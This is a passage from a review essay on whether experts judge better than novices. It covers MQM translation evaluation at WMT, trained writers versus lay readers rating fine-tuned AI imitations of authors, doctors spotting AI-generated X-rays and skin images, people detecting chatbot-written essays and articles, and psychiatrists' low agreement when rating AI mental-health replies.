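
Freitag and colleagues applied MQM to translations from the 2020 edition of the annual contest between systems at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT). They used 1,418 segments translated from English to German and 2,000 from Chinese to English. Each segment had ten translations, some of them by humans. Six professionals per language pair marked the errors with the full documents in view. Another six professionals scored the translations from 0 to 6, and so did crowd workers, 276 for German and 70 for Chinese.

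| Translation | Crowd workers (0–6) | Professionals (0–6) | Professionals, error points |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German, first human | 5.31 | 5.16 | 0.75 |
| English to German, second human | 5.20 | 4.90 | 0.91 |
| English to German, paraphrased human | 5.04 | 4.32 | 1.41 |
| English to German, best machine | 5.11 | 3.95 | 2.02 |
| Chinese to English, first human | 5.09 | 4.34 | 3.43 |
| Chinese to English, second human | 5.03 | 4.29 | 3.62 |
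| Chinese to English, best machine | 5.04 | 4.03 | 5.03 |

The professionals ranked every human translation above every machine translation. For German, the best machine translation received 2.7 times as many error points as the best human one. The crowd workers also ranked the two ordinary human translations first for German, but by a gap of only 0.20 of a point, compared with 1.21 for the professionals. For Chinese, the crowd workers' scores for all ten translations were within 0.28 of a point of each other, and the second human translation came seventh. The crowd workers mostly scored the translations closer together than the professionals did, and reversed the order only where their own scores were already close.

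In WMT's official ratings for Chinese to English, crowd workers judged the human translation even more harshly, and it ranked last of nine. Those workers read no Chinese and compared each version with another human translation, so they may have marked down a translator for choosing different words. Toral (2020) had already raised the same objection to a claim of parity for German to English in *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation*. The 0–6 scores avoid this problem, so they compare experts and novices more fairly.

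Freitag and colleagues treated the professionals' error marks as the standard, which would make professionals accurate by definition. Two results suggest that the standard reflects more than professional taste. The separate pool of professionals, using plain scores, produced nearly the same rankings. Automatic metrics (programs that score translations) also agreed more closely with the professionals' error marks than with WMT's official ratings. For Chinese to English, their average correlation was 0.55 with the error marks and 0.32 with the WMT ratings, though neither was statistically significant with so few systems.

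The paraphrased German translation helps explain the crowd's scores. Linguists made it by rewording an existing human translation as freely as they could, with synonyms and new sentence structures. The crowd ranked it below two machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above every machine system. Freitag and colleagues concluded that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to rate. When the word order matches the original, a rater can check the translation phrase by phrase. A restructured sentence takes more work because the rater has to decide whether the meaning has survived, and unfamiliar wording can look like a mistake. MQM makes it harder to penalise a free translation unfairly, since the rater must mark the wrong words.

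Professional translators may also be lenient towards literal machine output. Läubli, Sennrich and Volk suspected this of their accuracy raters, most of whom were native Chinese speakers. AI judges may have the same weakness. The system in *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) gave human-edited machine translations an average rank of 1.3, compared with 13.3 for translations written from scratch. The system might favour text close to the source, or the edited versions may simply have been more polished.

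### Human translations lose first place

By 2023 WMT had replaced its monolingual crowd workers with professionals, who then began to rank machine translations above human ones. *REBEAL* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) tracked how the human reference, the translation that the organisers commission as a model answer, ranked in WMT's MQM ratings. It came first in five of six language pairs in 2022 and 2023, and in none of three in 2024. In English to German, the only pair that appears in all three years, the references came first and third of 16 in 2022, first of 13 in 2023, and sixth and ninth of 19 in 2024.

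The quality of a reference depends on the translator who wrote it. Between 19% and 87% of reference segments contained at least one marked error, depending on the language pair, and the Chinese-to-English reference already ranked 12th of 16 in 2023. But in WMT's official 2024 ranking, which used a simpler form of error marking, the human reference was in the top group for 7 of 11 language pairs. WMT (2026) now also uses edited machine output and automatically generated text as references.

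In 2018, crowd workers failed to notice that the human translations were better. The later raters, who were professionals, preferred the machine translations and may well have been right. The human translations' loss of first place concerns the quality of translators' work, and by itself it tells us little about how well translators judge translations.

Professionals also rate translations differently when they see them side by side. Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive ESA*, had professionals rate ten English-to-Japanese translations. The human version came fifth, 4.9 points out of 100 behind the leader, when they saw one translation at a time, but third, 1.9 points behind, when they saw three together. Raters working side by side agreed with each other more closely and worked about 30% faster, although they marked slightly fewer errors.

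### Lost skill or harder errors?

Professionals may have lost their advantage as judges, or the remaining errors may be too rare and subtle to catch in one pass.

The best evidence that human annotators can do worse than automatic metrics comes from *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025). Researchers normally rank metrics by how well they agree with human ratings. Proietti and colleagues included human annotators in this ranking, and the best metrics often equalled or beat them.

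A metric can agree with a professional translator more closely than a second professional does, yet still be less accurate than the two professionals' average. Suppose each professional's scores have a correlation of 0.7 with a translation's true quality, a metric's scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the errors of all three are unrelated. The professionals' scores would then have a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other, while the metric's would have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with either professional's. The metric would be more accurate than either professional alone, but the average of their scores would have a slightly higher correlation with true quality, at 0.81. If the professionals shared a bias, a metric trained on ratings like theirs could also agree more closely with them by reproducing it.

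Professionals miss many translation errors on a first pass. In *MQM Re-Annotation*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2025) gave professionals finished error marks to review, without saying who had made the marks. When professionals reviewed their own marks on English-to-German translations, they deleted 10% and added new ones equal to 41% of the original number. The first pass had therefore caught only about 69% of the errors that the same person accepted after the second. For Chinese to English, the figure was about 75%. Professionals who reviewed a colleague's marks added even more.

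Two checks suggest that most of the extra marks were not just fussiness. After both sets of marks had been through a second pass, separate raters agreed on which of two German translations was better about 65% of the time, up from 57%. Riley and colleagues also planted false marks on words that nobody had flagged. Reviewers deleted 82% of these in Chinese to English and 71% in English to German, although one reviewer left 79% unchanged. However, no answer key confirmed the extra marks, and higher agreement does not prove that they were accurate.

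Much of the difficulty seems to come from how subtle the errors are. Almaghout, Federmann and Gao (2026), in *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation*, measured how far annotators' marks overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. On WMT's 2023 translations, the score was 0.45 for major errors, 0.33 for minor errors, and 0.10 for deciding which segments had no errors. Four language models, none among the strongest available by then, mostly matched the human marks less closely than the annotators matched each other.

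Human annotators agreed almost perfectly when a fault was obvious. Most of the translations meant to be in Egyptian Arabic were in Modern Standard Arabic instead. The instructions said to give a zero to any translation in the wrong variety, and the annotators consistently did. The models had the same instruction but gave high scores because the translations were otherwise accurate.

According to *In the Blind* (2026), annotators in WMT's 2026 evaluation marked 561,481 errors in 102,060 items, or about 5.5 each, and called nearly half of them major. But that total covers 48 systems of very uneven quality, and the best ones make fewer errors on ordinary text, which leaves fewer for a judge's training to help detect. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, called for an end to testing on easy material. Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues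 (2026) discuss a typical sentence from the 2026 test, on which most of the marked errors were matters of taste.

The evidence therefore favours subtle errors over lost skill as the explanation, but it cannot show whether professionals still judge translations better than novices. Freitag and colleagues' test of systems from 2020 is the most recent of these studies to compare professionals with crowd workers. The later studies of human references, side-by-side rating, second passes and annotator agreement did not include novices. Crowd workers might now do nearly as well as professionals, or miss almost everything that professionals catch on a second pass.

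Kim and colleagues asked two native speakers per language to choose between clean translations and deliberately corrupted ones, and the speakers chose the clean version 99.8% of the time. But many of the errors were obvious, such as a sentence in the wrong language, and the speakers could compare each corrupted translation with the clean one. No professionals took the test.

Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues have collected 3,456 inputs in 109 languages that leading systems translate badly, each with a rule stating what a correct translation must get right. One input is "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." Leading systems translated "nurses" into Czech with a feminine word, although the nurses must be men. Researchers could now run a better test by showing such translations to Czech translators and ordinary Czech readers, then using the rules as an answer key to count how many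 in each group notice the errors.

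## Trained writers and general readers judging AI fiction

Readers of fiction have no original to check a text against, as translators do, so their verdicts are preferences. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had trained writers and general readers choose between human and AI imitations of well-known authors without knowing which was which. The trained writers strongly preferred the human imitations until the researchers trained the AI on those authors' books.

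### The experiment

The experts were 28 writers. Of these, 27 had taken or were taking a Master of Fine Arts (MFA), the main American postgraduate degree in creative writing, and one came from a PhD programme in English. Nearly all had published in literary magazines.

The trained writers first wrote passages themselves, choosing whom to imitate from a list of 50 authors that ran from Virginia Woolf to Stephen King. For each author, they received 20 sample excerpts, a description of the style and a summary of one real passage, and wrote a version of that passage in 200 to 450 words. The summary for Ottessa Moshfegh, for example, describes a narrator who buys a video recorder on 11 September 2001 and keeps rewatching a woman's leap from the North Tower. The writers earned $75 per passage and had no deadline. Three writers imitated each author, producing 150 passages.

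AI models did the same task in two ways. The first was prompting, which leaves the model unchanged. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro had to pick up the style from the same examples and instructions the writers received. The second was fine-tuning, which changes a model by training it further on chosen material. The researchers bought the ebooks of 30 living authors from the list, cut them into short passages and had GPT-4o summarise each one. For each author, they then trained a separate version of GPT-4o to turn the summaries back into the author's own prose, leaving out the passage it would later have to imitate. Fine-tuning used on average 583 times as much text as prompting.

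The 28 writers then judged the passages, but never their own. The researchers also recruited 131 university-educated lay judges online from Britain and the United States. Each judge saw a human and an AI version of the same passage and chose the better written one. In a separate task, judges also saw the real author's passage and chose the imitation closer to it in style. Three writers and five lay judges assessed each pair, and each group's verdict was its majority vote.

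| Question and type of AI text | Experts preferred the human text | Lay judges preferred the human text | Gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 |
| Quality, fine-tuned | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 |
| Style, prompted | 72.0% | 52.7% | 19.3 |
| Style, fine-tuned | 18.9% | 20.0% | −1.1 |

After the researchers fine-tuned the models, the experts preferred the AI text for quality in 62% of pairs and for style in 81%. Dhillon said in an interview that the biggest surprise was how much the outcome depended on the way the researchers used the models (University of Michigan, *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it*, 2026).

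The two conditions differed in more than fine-tuning. The prompted texts came from three models and covered 50 authors, while the fine-tuned texts all came from GPT-4o and covered 30. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025), a companion paper on the same experiment, gives results for each model. Individual experts chose GPT-4o's text for quality 19% of the time when it was only prompted and 58% of the time after fine-tuning, so the change is large even within one model. But they chose Claude's prompted text 43% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split. All three models date from 2024, so the experts' 82.7% preference for human writing is weak evidence of how they would judge prompted text from current models.

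### What the experts had objected to

Judges had to explain each choice and quote from the passages. Lay judges mostly praised text that flowed well or was easy to follow. One complained about the length of the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace, who was famous for long sentences. The experts wrote longer explanations, averaging 126 words to the lay judges' 79, and paid more attention to the narrator's voice, the imagery and what the details revealed about a character.

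They often made the same complaints about the prompted texts. Gemini's imitation of the essayist Roxane Gay described its narrator as "a mess of contradictions", "a walking paradox in pink" and "a kaleidoscope of conflicting emotions". One expert lost count of how often it repeated this idea, and noted that it gave no concrete examples. The human version described a rat on a subway platform and returned to it at the end as an image of the narrator.

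Experts compared one human-written passage with versions by prompted GPT-4o and a fine-tuned model. The passage imitated the satirical novelist Tony Tulathimutte and described a man named Kant who comes out as gay by email and gets disappointingly mild replies. All three experts preferred it to the GPT-4o version, in which the following weeks "stretched out like an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and the last lines explained the point of the story. But the fine-tuned version beat the same human passage by three votes to none. It described the replies as "a turbocharged Like button", and the experts praised its distinctive voice. One expert now found the human passage distant and expository.

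Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to measure what had changed by running every passage through Pangram, a program that detects AI text. It flagged 97% of the prompted texts and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Experts were much less likely to choose prompted texts with high Pangram scores. This largely repeats the finding that experts preferred the human texts, because nearly all the human texts scored close to 0 and nearly all the prompted texts scored close to 1. After fine-tuning, almost every score was close to 0, so any such relationship would have been hard to detect.

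The count of clichés is more informative. A Claude model listed possible clichés in each passage, and two of the researchers kept only those they both accepted. The share of words in clichés accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices under prompting, and almost none of it after fine-tuning. Adding two other measured features of the text raised the figure under prompting to only about 25%. Clichés clearly put the experts off, but most of what they disliked is harder to count.

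Prose quality is a large part of what judges assess in a short literary passage, so a text with fewer clichés and a stronger voice is better in that respect, whereas polish in a radiology report is only a surface cue. Fine-tuning removed the cues that experts had used to reject AI text, partly by correcting real faults.

### How far the gap closed

Chakrabarty and Dhillon found no significant difference between expert and lay judges after fine-tuning, but the latest analysis in the companion paper shows one. That analysis uses the same experts but 516 general readers, and it counts each judgement separately instead of taking a majority vote for each pair.

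Majority votes treat a three-to-two verdict the same as five to nothing, but this loss of information does not explain the disagreement between experts and general readers. When Chakrabarty and colleagues first counted individual judgements, with the original 131 lay judges, 58% of the experts' choices and 61% of the lay judges' choices on quality favoured the fine-tuned AI, and the difference was not significant. With 516 general readers, the lay figure rose to 70% and the difference became highly significant. On style, the experts chose the AI 74% of the time and the general readers 80%, also a significant difference. The larger sample made small differences easier to detect, but the lay figure for quality also rose above its original margin of error, about 56% to 65%, so the later recruits may have had somewhat different tastes.

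On these larger numbers, the gap between trained writers and general readers on quality fell from about 30 points under prompting to 12 after fine-tuning, and the gap on style fell from about 22 to 6. Fine-tuning shrank both gaps by more than half but did not clearly eliminate them.

The groups may have disagreed about many particular passages even though their totals were similar. In the majority votes on quality, the experts preferred the fine-tuned AI in 56 of 90 pairs and the lay judges in 62. With those totals, they could have disagreed on as few as 6 pairs or as many as 62. In one case, a lay judge had to reread the fine-tuned AI's Tulathimutte passage and preferred the simpler human one, while the experts liked the AI passage for its voice.

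The experts' preference for the AI texts on quality is also less certain than their preference on style. The 90 pairs contain only 30 fine-tuned texts, because each was compared with three human passages. If a good AI text tended to win all three of its comparisons, the experiment produced closer to 30 independent results than 90. In the extreme case of only 30, the experts' 62% on quality would have a margin of error of about ±17 points, so the range would include an even split. The 81% on style would still be clearly above half.

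### Better writing or worse judging?

Good judges should change their preference when the writing they had rejected becomes better than the writing they had chosen. If trained writers' preferences move closer to those of general readers, that alone does not show that the trained writers lost any skill. Without an answer key for quality, nobody can calculate how well they distinguished better writing from worse before and after the shift.

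Other evidence suggests that the trained writers kept judging carefully. They chose the AI's style in 81% of pairs after fine-tuning, while people who cannot tell two texts apart should choose each about half the time. This counts against Chakrabarty and Dhillon's suggestion that fine-tuning makes AI writing "indistinguishable even to trained writers". The trained writers also agreed with each other more about quality after fine-tuning. Their kappa rose from 0.41 to 0.67, whereas random choices would have brought it close to zero. Lay judges hardly agreed with each other in either condition.

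Experts also judged style and quality more separately. The correlation between their two judgments fell from 0.64 to 0.39, while for general readers it fell only from 0.52 to 0.45. Chakrabarty and colleagues think that in the prompting condition, the same telltale faults had counted against the AI on both style and quality.

The experts' high agreement could still reflect shared taste, since they came from similar programmes. One of them compared the "homogenizing voice of AI" to the effect of MFA programmes on their students. The human passages came from those programmes too, so the experts' early preference for them may have come partly from having learned to write that way.

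The experts had also written for the study, so although they did not know which passages were human, they could guess that some came from their peers. Rivalry might have made them harsher towards human work, or loyalty might have made them kinder. Neither easily explains why the same people favoured human writing in one condition and AI writing in the other, unless fine-tuning also made the human passages harder to identify. Judges from outside the study, such as editors, would have avoided this problem.

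The instructions may have favoured smooth writing, since they listed coherence, fluency and effectiveness as criteria but not originality. One writer later worried that they had looked mainly for readability and picked the easier text over the more unusual one. Before the judging, the researchers had also asked GPT-4o to correct grammar, awkward phrasing and logical inconsistencies in the fine-tuned passages. They wanted to stop small mistakes from affecting the results, but experts might have been especially good at noticing some of them.

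Imitation is a narrower test than original work. The summary supplied the events and characters, so the judges could not assess whether the AI could invent a story worth telling. Imitation also favored the fine-tuned models, because they had trained on an author's books while the writers had 20 excerpts. This makes the comparison between writers and models uneven, but it matters less for studying how well people judge the results.

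The short length is a more serious limitation. A 450-word passage can show whether the prose is good, but a reader needs far more text to notice that a character's motives stop making sense or that the plot goes nowhere. Experts might regain a large advantage when judging a whole novel, where the faults are in the structure. *The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) argues that long fiction remains difficult for AI. Its preliminary results from complete AI-generated novels suggest that the same model writes very different fiction depending on the prompts and workflow, so a single test using novels would not settle whether experts have this advantage.

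Chakrabarty and colleagues cite two pieces of journalism as independent support. In a 2026 New York Times quiz, more than 86,000 readers compared AI and human passages, and 54% preferred the AI passages. That supports the finding about general readers, but we can't tell whether trained readers differed because the result combines all readers. The New Yorker reported that accomplished novelists struggled to tell fine-tuned imitations from human writing, which is evidence about whether they could identify the source of the writing rather than how good they thought it was.

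### The writers' loss of confidence

A few weeks after the judging, 21 of the writers agreed to an interview about the results. Many were shaken. One had expected to be better at telling AI writing from human writing and was "pretty horrified". Another, who often edited school essays and felt able to spot AI-generated ones, called the fine-tuned passages "surprising and frightening". A third began to doubt their grasp of language, and a fourth expected to start running students' work through AI detectors.

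The interviews were not a fair test of whether this loss of confidence was justified. Before the interview, each writer received ten pairs in which a judge had preferred the AI's passage to the writer's own, and five in which the writer had preferred the AI's passage to a colleague's. Even a writer who had preferred the human passage in most pairs would have seen only the exceptions. The researchers also did not record how confident the writers were in each verdict, so it is unclear whether they were overconfident before or too doubtful afterwards.

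Some writers responded that the value of writing lies in the process, because it is a way of thinking that people give up when they let a machine do it. Others treated their choices as mistakes. One said, "You want to always be picking the person," although the researchers had asked which passage was better written.

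## Recognising AI-made images and text

In 2025, 17 radiologists rated the technical quality of 154 X-rays and gave a diagnosis for each. ChatGPT had made half of the images, but nobody had told the radiologists. When the researchers asked whether they had noticed anything unusual, seven mentioned AI-generated images.

This was the first phase of a study by Mickael Tordjman and colleagues, which the journal *Radiology* published in March 2026. According to RSNA's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, the radiologists came from 12 centres in six countries and had up to 40 years' experience. They saw 264 X-rays over the whole study, half of them fake.

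In the paper's abstract, which Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists* reprints, 41% of radiologists (seven of 17) noticed without prompting that the set contained AI images. Some news reports misreported that figure. MedBound Times' *AI-Generated X-Rays Fool Radiologists and Chatbots* gave it as the share of fake images that radiologists identified.

In the second phase, the radiologists knew that some of the X-rays were fake and labelled each one real or AI-generated. They averaged 75%, with individual scores from 58% to 92%. Somebody guessing on 154 images would score 58% or more only about 3% of the time, so even the lowest scorer could probably tell them apart slightly better than chance. On another 110 chest X-rays, with fakes from a specialised Stanford model called RoentGen, the average was 70%.

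As with the passport officers, years of experience did not correlate with accuracy. But musculoskeletal radiologists, who specialise in bones and joints, did significantly better than the others. Tordjman described the fakes as too perfect, with overly smooth bones, unnaturally straight spines and very clean fractures. Bone specialists are well placed to notice these features, so their knowledge of the subject probably helped, although a group of 17 can't have included many of them.

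### Did junior doctors do better?

Two other medical studies found that less experienced doctors were better at spotting fakes. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists four pictures of faces with vitiligo, a disease that causes white patches on the skin. One was ChatGPT's first response to a short prompt, and the others were real photographs from the web. Eight of nine residents (doctors still in specialist training) recognised the fake, but only eight of 22 experienced dermatologists did. All three leading vitiligo specialists in the experienced group thought the fake was real.

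Shapiro and colleagues suggest that the experienced dermatologists may have recognised the disease so quickly that they did not examine the image critically. The study's accuracy figures don't fit this explanation well, because they imply that these dermatologists were suspicious of real photographs, wrongly judging them AI-generated 40 times out of 66 (61%). The residents made this mistake 12 times out of 27 (44%). Anyone who called all four pictures real would have scored 75%, while the residents scored 64% and the experienced group 39%.

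The difference in spotting the fake is statistically significant (p = 0.015), but if one more resident had missed it, p would have been about 0.054. The test accounts for chance in which dermatologists took part but not in which picture ChatGPT produced, and another fake might have reversed the order of the groups. The residents were also younger, so they may simply have been more familiar with digital images.

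In *Assessing realism of artificial intelligence-generated colorectal polyp images*, Sodmann, Weber and colleagues (2026) asked 53 endoscopists to tell 20 real pictures of polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, from 20 AI-generated ones. The endoscopists correctly identified 66% of the fakes and 80% of the real pictures, or 73% overall. The seven who had performed 400 to 1,000 colonoscopies were more accurate than the 46 who had performed more than 1,000.

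The paper gives a p-value below 0.001 for that difference, but it may overstate the certainty of its results. For example, it gives the 66% a margin of ±1 point, but 1,060 judgements would have a margin of about ±3 points even if they were all independent. Seven people are also too few to represent less experienced endoscopists in general.

None of these three studies tested people without medical training, so none measured the expert advantage. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, found that 165 users of a website averaged 54% at telling real photographs from images made by the generator Midjourney. But Pavão deliberately chose difficult pictures, so we can't compare that 54% with the radiologists' 75% to estimate how much medical training helps.

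### X-rays from newer generators

*Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer image generators, one from OpenAI and one from Google. Four radiologists looked at 320 real X-rays of diseased chests and 1,280 fakes, one at a time, without knowing what share were fake. They recognised 45% of the fakes and wrongly flagged 7.6% of the real X-rays as fake.

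Those rates give a d′ of 1.31. The 75% in Tordjman and colleagues' study corresponds to a d′ of about 1.35 if the radiologists were equally inclined to call an image real or fake. Discrimination was therefore about the same in the two studies, though they used different readers and images. The newer fakes got past the four radiologists more than half the time largely because these radiologists were reluctant to call anything fake.

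The generators made some X-rays from a written description alone. For others, they also received a healthy person's X-ray and altered it to show the disease. The radiologists recognised 56% of the X-rays made from text alone as AI-made but only 34% of the altered ones, probably because an altered X-ray keeps a real person's anatomy and the texture of a real image.

Each radiologist then saw the altered X-rays they had missed, each beside a real one of the same disease, and had to pick the fake. The paper's counts give these results for the four readers:

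| Reader's experience | Altered X-rays recognised on their own | Missed X-rays recognised side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 43% | 98% |
| 16 years | 30% | 92% |
| 13 years | 51% | 71% |
| 4 years | 12% | 69% |

Guessing would score 50% in the side-by-side test. Because every pair contains exactly one fake, a reader's reluctance to say "fake" doesn't affect the score. The most experienced readers did best on this test, which is some evidence against the idea that experience is a handicap. But there were only four readers, and the one with 13 years' experience had already caught the most fakes, so the fakes that remained for that reader may have been harder. Hospitals also rarely have a matching real X-ray for comparison.

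### Training people to spot fakes

*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) found that even a short lesson can help. In 2024, the researchers tested 32 US government intelligence analysts, who at first classified 72% of images correctly. An instructor then spent 30 minutes showing them common faults in AI-generated pictures, such as malformed hands, plastic-looking textures and inconsistent shadows.

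The analysts' accuracy rose by 9 percentage points after the lesson (95% interval: about 3 to 15). Some analysts saw a given image before the lesson and others saw it afterwards, so easier images can't explain the gain. Most of the improvement was on real photographs, which the analysts became less likely to call fake. In earlier studies, training often made people better at catching fakes but worse at recognising real images, which can happen if people merely become more suspicious.

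Natural ability matters too. In *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found that super-recognisers were better at spotting synthetic faces than people with ordinary face-recognition skills.

### Teachers and student essays

Teachers' experience of reading student essays might help them notice when a student didn't write one. *Do teachers spot AI?* (Fleckenstein, Meyer and colleagues, 2024) tested whether teachers could tell student essays from essays written by an early version of ChatGPT. The novices were 89 trainee teachers at a German university, and the experts were 200 teachers who spoke English as a first language, mostly from Britain and North America. Each participant read four English essays, two by school students and two by ChatGPT. The researchers had told ChatGPT to write one good essay and one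 weak one.

Both groups were badly overconfident. The trainees were right about 49% of the time, no better than guessing, but their average confidence was 77%. The experienced teachers were right about 55% of the time, with an average confidence of 80%.

The experienced teachers showed some skill with good essays, flagging 65% of ChatGPT's and 37% of the students' as AI-written. With weak essays, they flagged only 11% of ChatGPT's and 17% of the students'. They seem to have assumed that poor writing must come from a student. *Can educators distinguish between medical student and generative AI‐authored reflections?* reports the same belief among medical educators, most of whom took any mistake as a sign of a human author. This cue is reasonable, but it fails when a student asks ChatGPT for a mediocre essay.

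The two groups are hard to compare because the trainees were judging texts in a foreign language and, unlike the other group, knew that half of the essays came from ChatGPT. Both groups also saw the same two ChatGPT essays, so the finding about weak AI writing depends on a single text. Other tests of academics have also found low accuracy. In one test covered by the systematic review *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), 63 university lecturers recognised 57% of AI texts and 64% of human ones.

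### People who write with chatbots

In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) found some people who were extremely good at recognising AI-generated text. They first hired five freelancers to judge 60 nonfiction articles, half of them written by GPT-4o. Four of the freelancers did not use chatbots for writing, and they did about as well as guessing, though they felt confident. The fifth, who edited AI-generated text every day, got almost everything right. Four more recruits with a similar background did similarly well.

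| Judges | Texts | AI texts recognised | Human texts called AI | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee teachers | All essays | 45% | 46% | 0.0 |
| Experienced teachers | Good essays | 65% | 37% | 0.7 |
| Experienced teachers | Weak essays | 11% | 17% | −0.3 |
| Four people who did not write with chatbots | GPT-4o articles | 57% | 52% | 0.1 |
| Five people who often did | GPT-4o articles | 93% | 3% | 3.3 |

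The five frequent users then judged another 240 articles without learning which answers were right. Some of the AI articles came from other models, and some had been paraphrased. For the last batch, the researchers collected the clues the five relied on and told OpenAI's o1-Pro to avoid them. Across all 300 articles, the majority vote of the five was wrong only once, when it labelled an AI article as human. It flagged none of the 150 human articles, although the true rate of false accusations could still be as high as 2%.

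Individuals were much less dependable than the vote. One of the five caught 93% of the paraphrased GPT-4o articles but only 17% of o1-Pro's, and none of the o1-Pro articles written to avoid the clues. This person had taken contractions and slang as signs of a human author, and o1-Pro used both. Another, who had never used Claude, wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the batch that also contained Claude's.

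The vote stayed accurate because the five relied on different clues. One noticed that AI articles kept quoting people called Emily or Sarah, and another checked whether quotations sounded natural. A panel of experts with the same training might gain less from voting.

Chatbot use may not be what made these five so good, because they used chatbots for work such as editing and copywriting and may already have been unusually careful readers. All the AI articles also came from prompted models rather than fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuning a model on one author's books, which won over the trained writers, might remove many of the clues that frequent users rely on.

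Those articles came from models released by the end of 2024. The best recent evidence on text is about software rather than people. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked language models whether a human or an AI had written each of 36,427 documents. Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97% of the entirely AI-generated texts and flagged only one of 9,687 human texts in English as AI-generated. It did about as well as Pangram, the specialised detector.

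Language models can also rely on misleading cues. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before chatbots existed. When it used this argument on texts in which an AI had written up a person's ideas, its accuracy fell from 80% to 35%. We can't tell from these results how well frequent users would do on text from current models, but magazines now have a cheaper way to screen submissions than hiring five frequent users.

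### Judging the source and judging the content

Radiologists who mistake a fake X-ray for a real one can still read what it shows. *Deepfake X-Rays Could Be Hard To Spot*, a summary in the urgent-care journal JUCM, reports that radiologists in Tordjman and colleagues' study correctly diagnosed about 92% of both the real and the fake images. Their failure to spot the fakes is therefore not evidence that they are bad at radiology.

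In the vitiligo study, too, the three leading specialists had the knowledge they needed to reject the fake picture but didn't apply it until they were told which one it was. All three then pointed out that the hair in the white patches had kept its colour, whereas real vitiligo often turns it white. None of the residents mentioned this, although nearly all had spotted the fake. They talked about odd textures, digital noise or a general feeling that something was off.

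Experience with AI output is thus separate from knowledge of the subject, though it has to be experience with the kind of output being judged. JUCM reports that radiologists who were more familiar with AI were no better at spotting the fake X-rays. But according to *AI-generated X-rays stump radiologists* (Blum, 2026), 76% of the radiologists did not know that tools like ChatGPT could produce realistic X-rays. Few of them can therefore have had much practice with such images. Russell and colleagues' frequent users, by contrast, had spent their time with the kind of text they were judging.

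Skill at spotting AI text is equally weak evidence that someone can judge whether the text is correct. Russell and colleagues chose articles that required no specialist knowledge and did not investigate the articles' accuracy.

The source can still matter a lot, even to people who judge content well. If a hacker puts a fake X-ray of healthy lungs into the record of a patient with pneumonia, a radiologist can describe the image correctly and still send the patient home untreated.

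## Psychiatrists and physicians grading AI health advice

Doctors grading AI health advice can use a textbook to check a factual claim, such as whether cold weather causes pneumonia. Textbooks help much less when doctors judge whether the advice is warm enough, cautious enough or right for the person asking. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate AI replies to people describing mental health problems. They agreed poorly on every quality they rated.

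The researchers invented messages on subjects from ADHD to suicidal thoughts, some stating the problem outright and others only hinting at it. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, for a total of 360 replies. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes practising with a rubric (a written scoring guide). They then rated every reply from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, without knowing which model wrote it.

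### What an intraclass correlation of 0.087 means

The study's main measure was the intraclass correlation for a single rater:

ICC = V(replies) ÷ [V(replies) + V(raters) + V(rest)]

V(raters) is the variation that comes from some raters being stricter overall, and V(rest) is the variation that comes from disagreements about particular replies and from noise. By convention, a figure below 0.40 is poor. The psychiatrists' figures ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clear a reply was about the AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. Only about 9% of the variation in boundary scores came from the replies themselves.

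The ICC can be low even when raters rank replies in the same order. If one rater gives three replies 3, 4 and 5 and another gives them 2, 3 and 4, their order is identical, but the ICC is 0.67. The ICC also falls when the replies are about equally good, because there is little real variation for raters to agree on. The psychiatrists' scores deviated by only about half a point on average.

Nagl's *SoK* (2026), a review of how people and models grade legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The figure for a single professor was 0.58, about twice the psychiatrists' best. The comparison is loose because exam essays probably vary more in quality than replies from four polished chatbots.

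Averaging several raters gives a steadier score. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has

k·r ÷ [1 + (k − 1)·r]

For 17 professors at 0.58, this gives 0.96, the same figure the 1968 study found for the whole panel. Reaching 0.96 on boundaries would take about 250 psychiatrists. Even agreement that high would not show that the average was right.

### Principle or noise?

Most of the disagreement over boundaries came from one psychiatrist, C. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 replies, while psychiatrist A gave a mix of 3s, 4s and 5s. C explained in a later interview that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. B, the third psychiatrist, cared most about whether the user would seek help, and worried that a safe but cold reply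 would make them close the chat.

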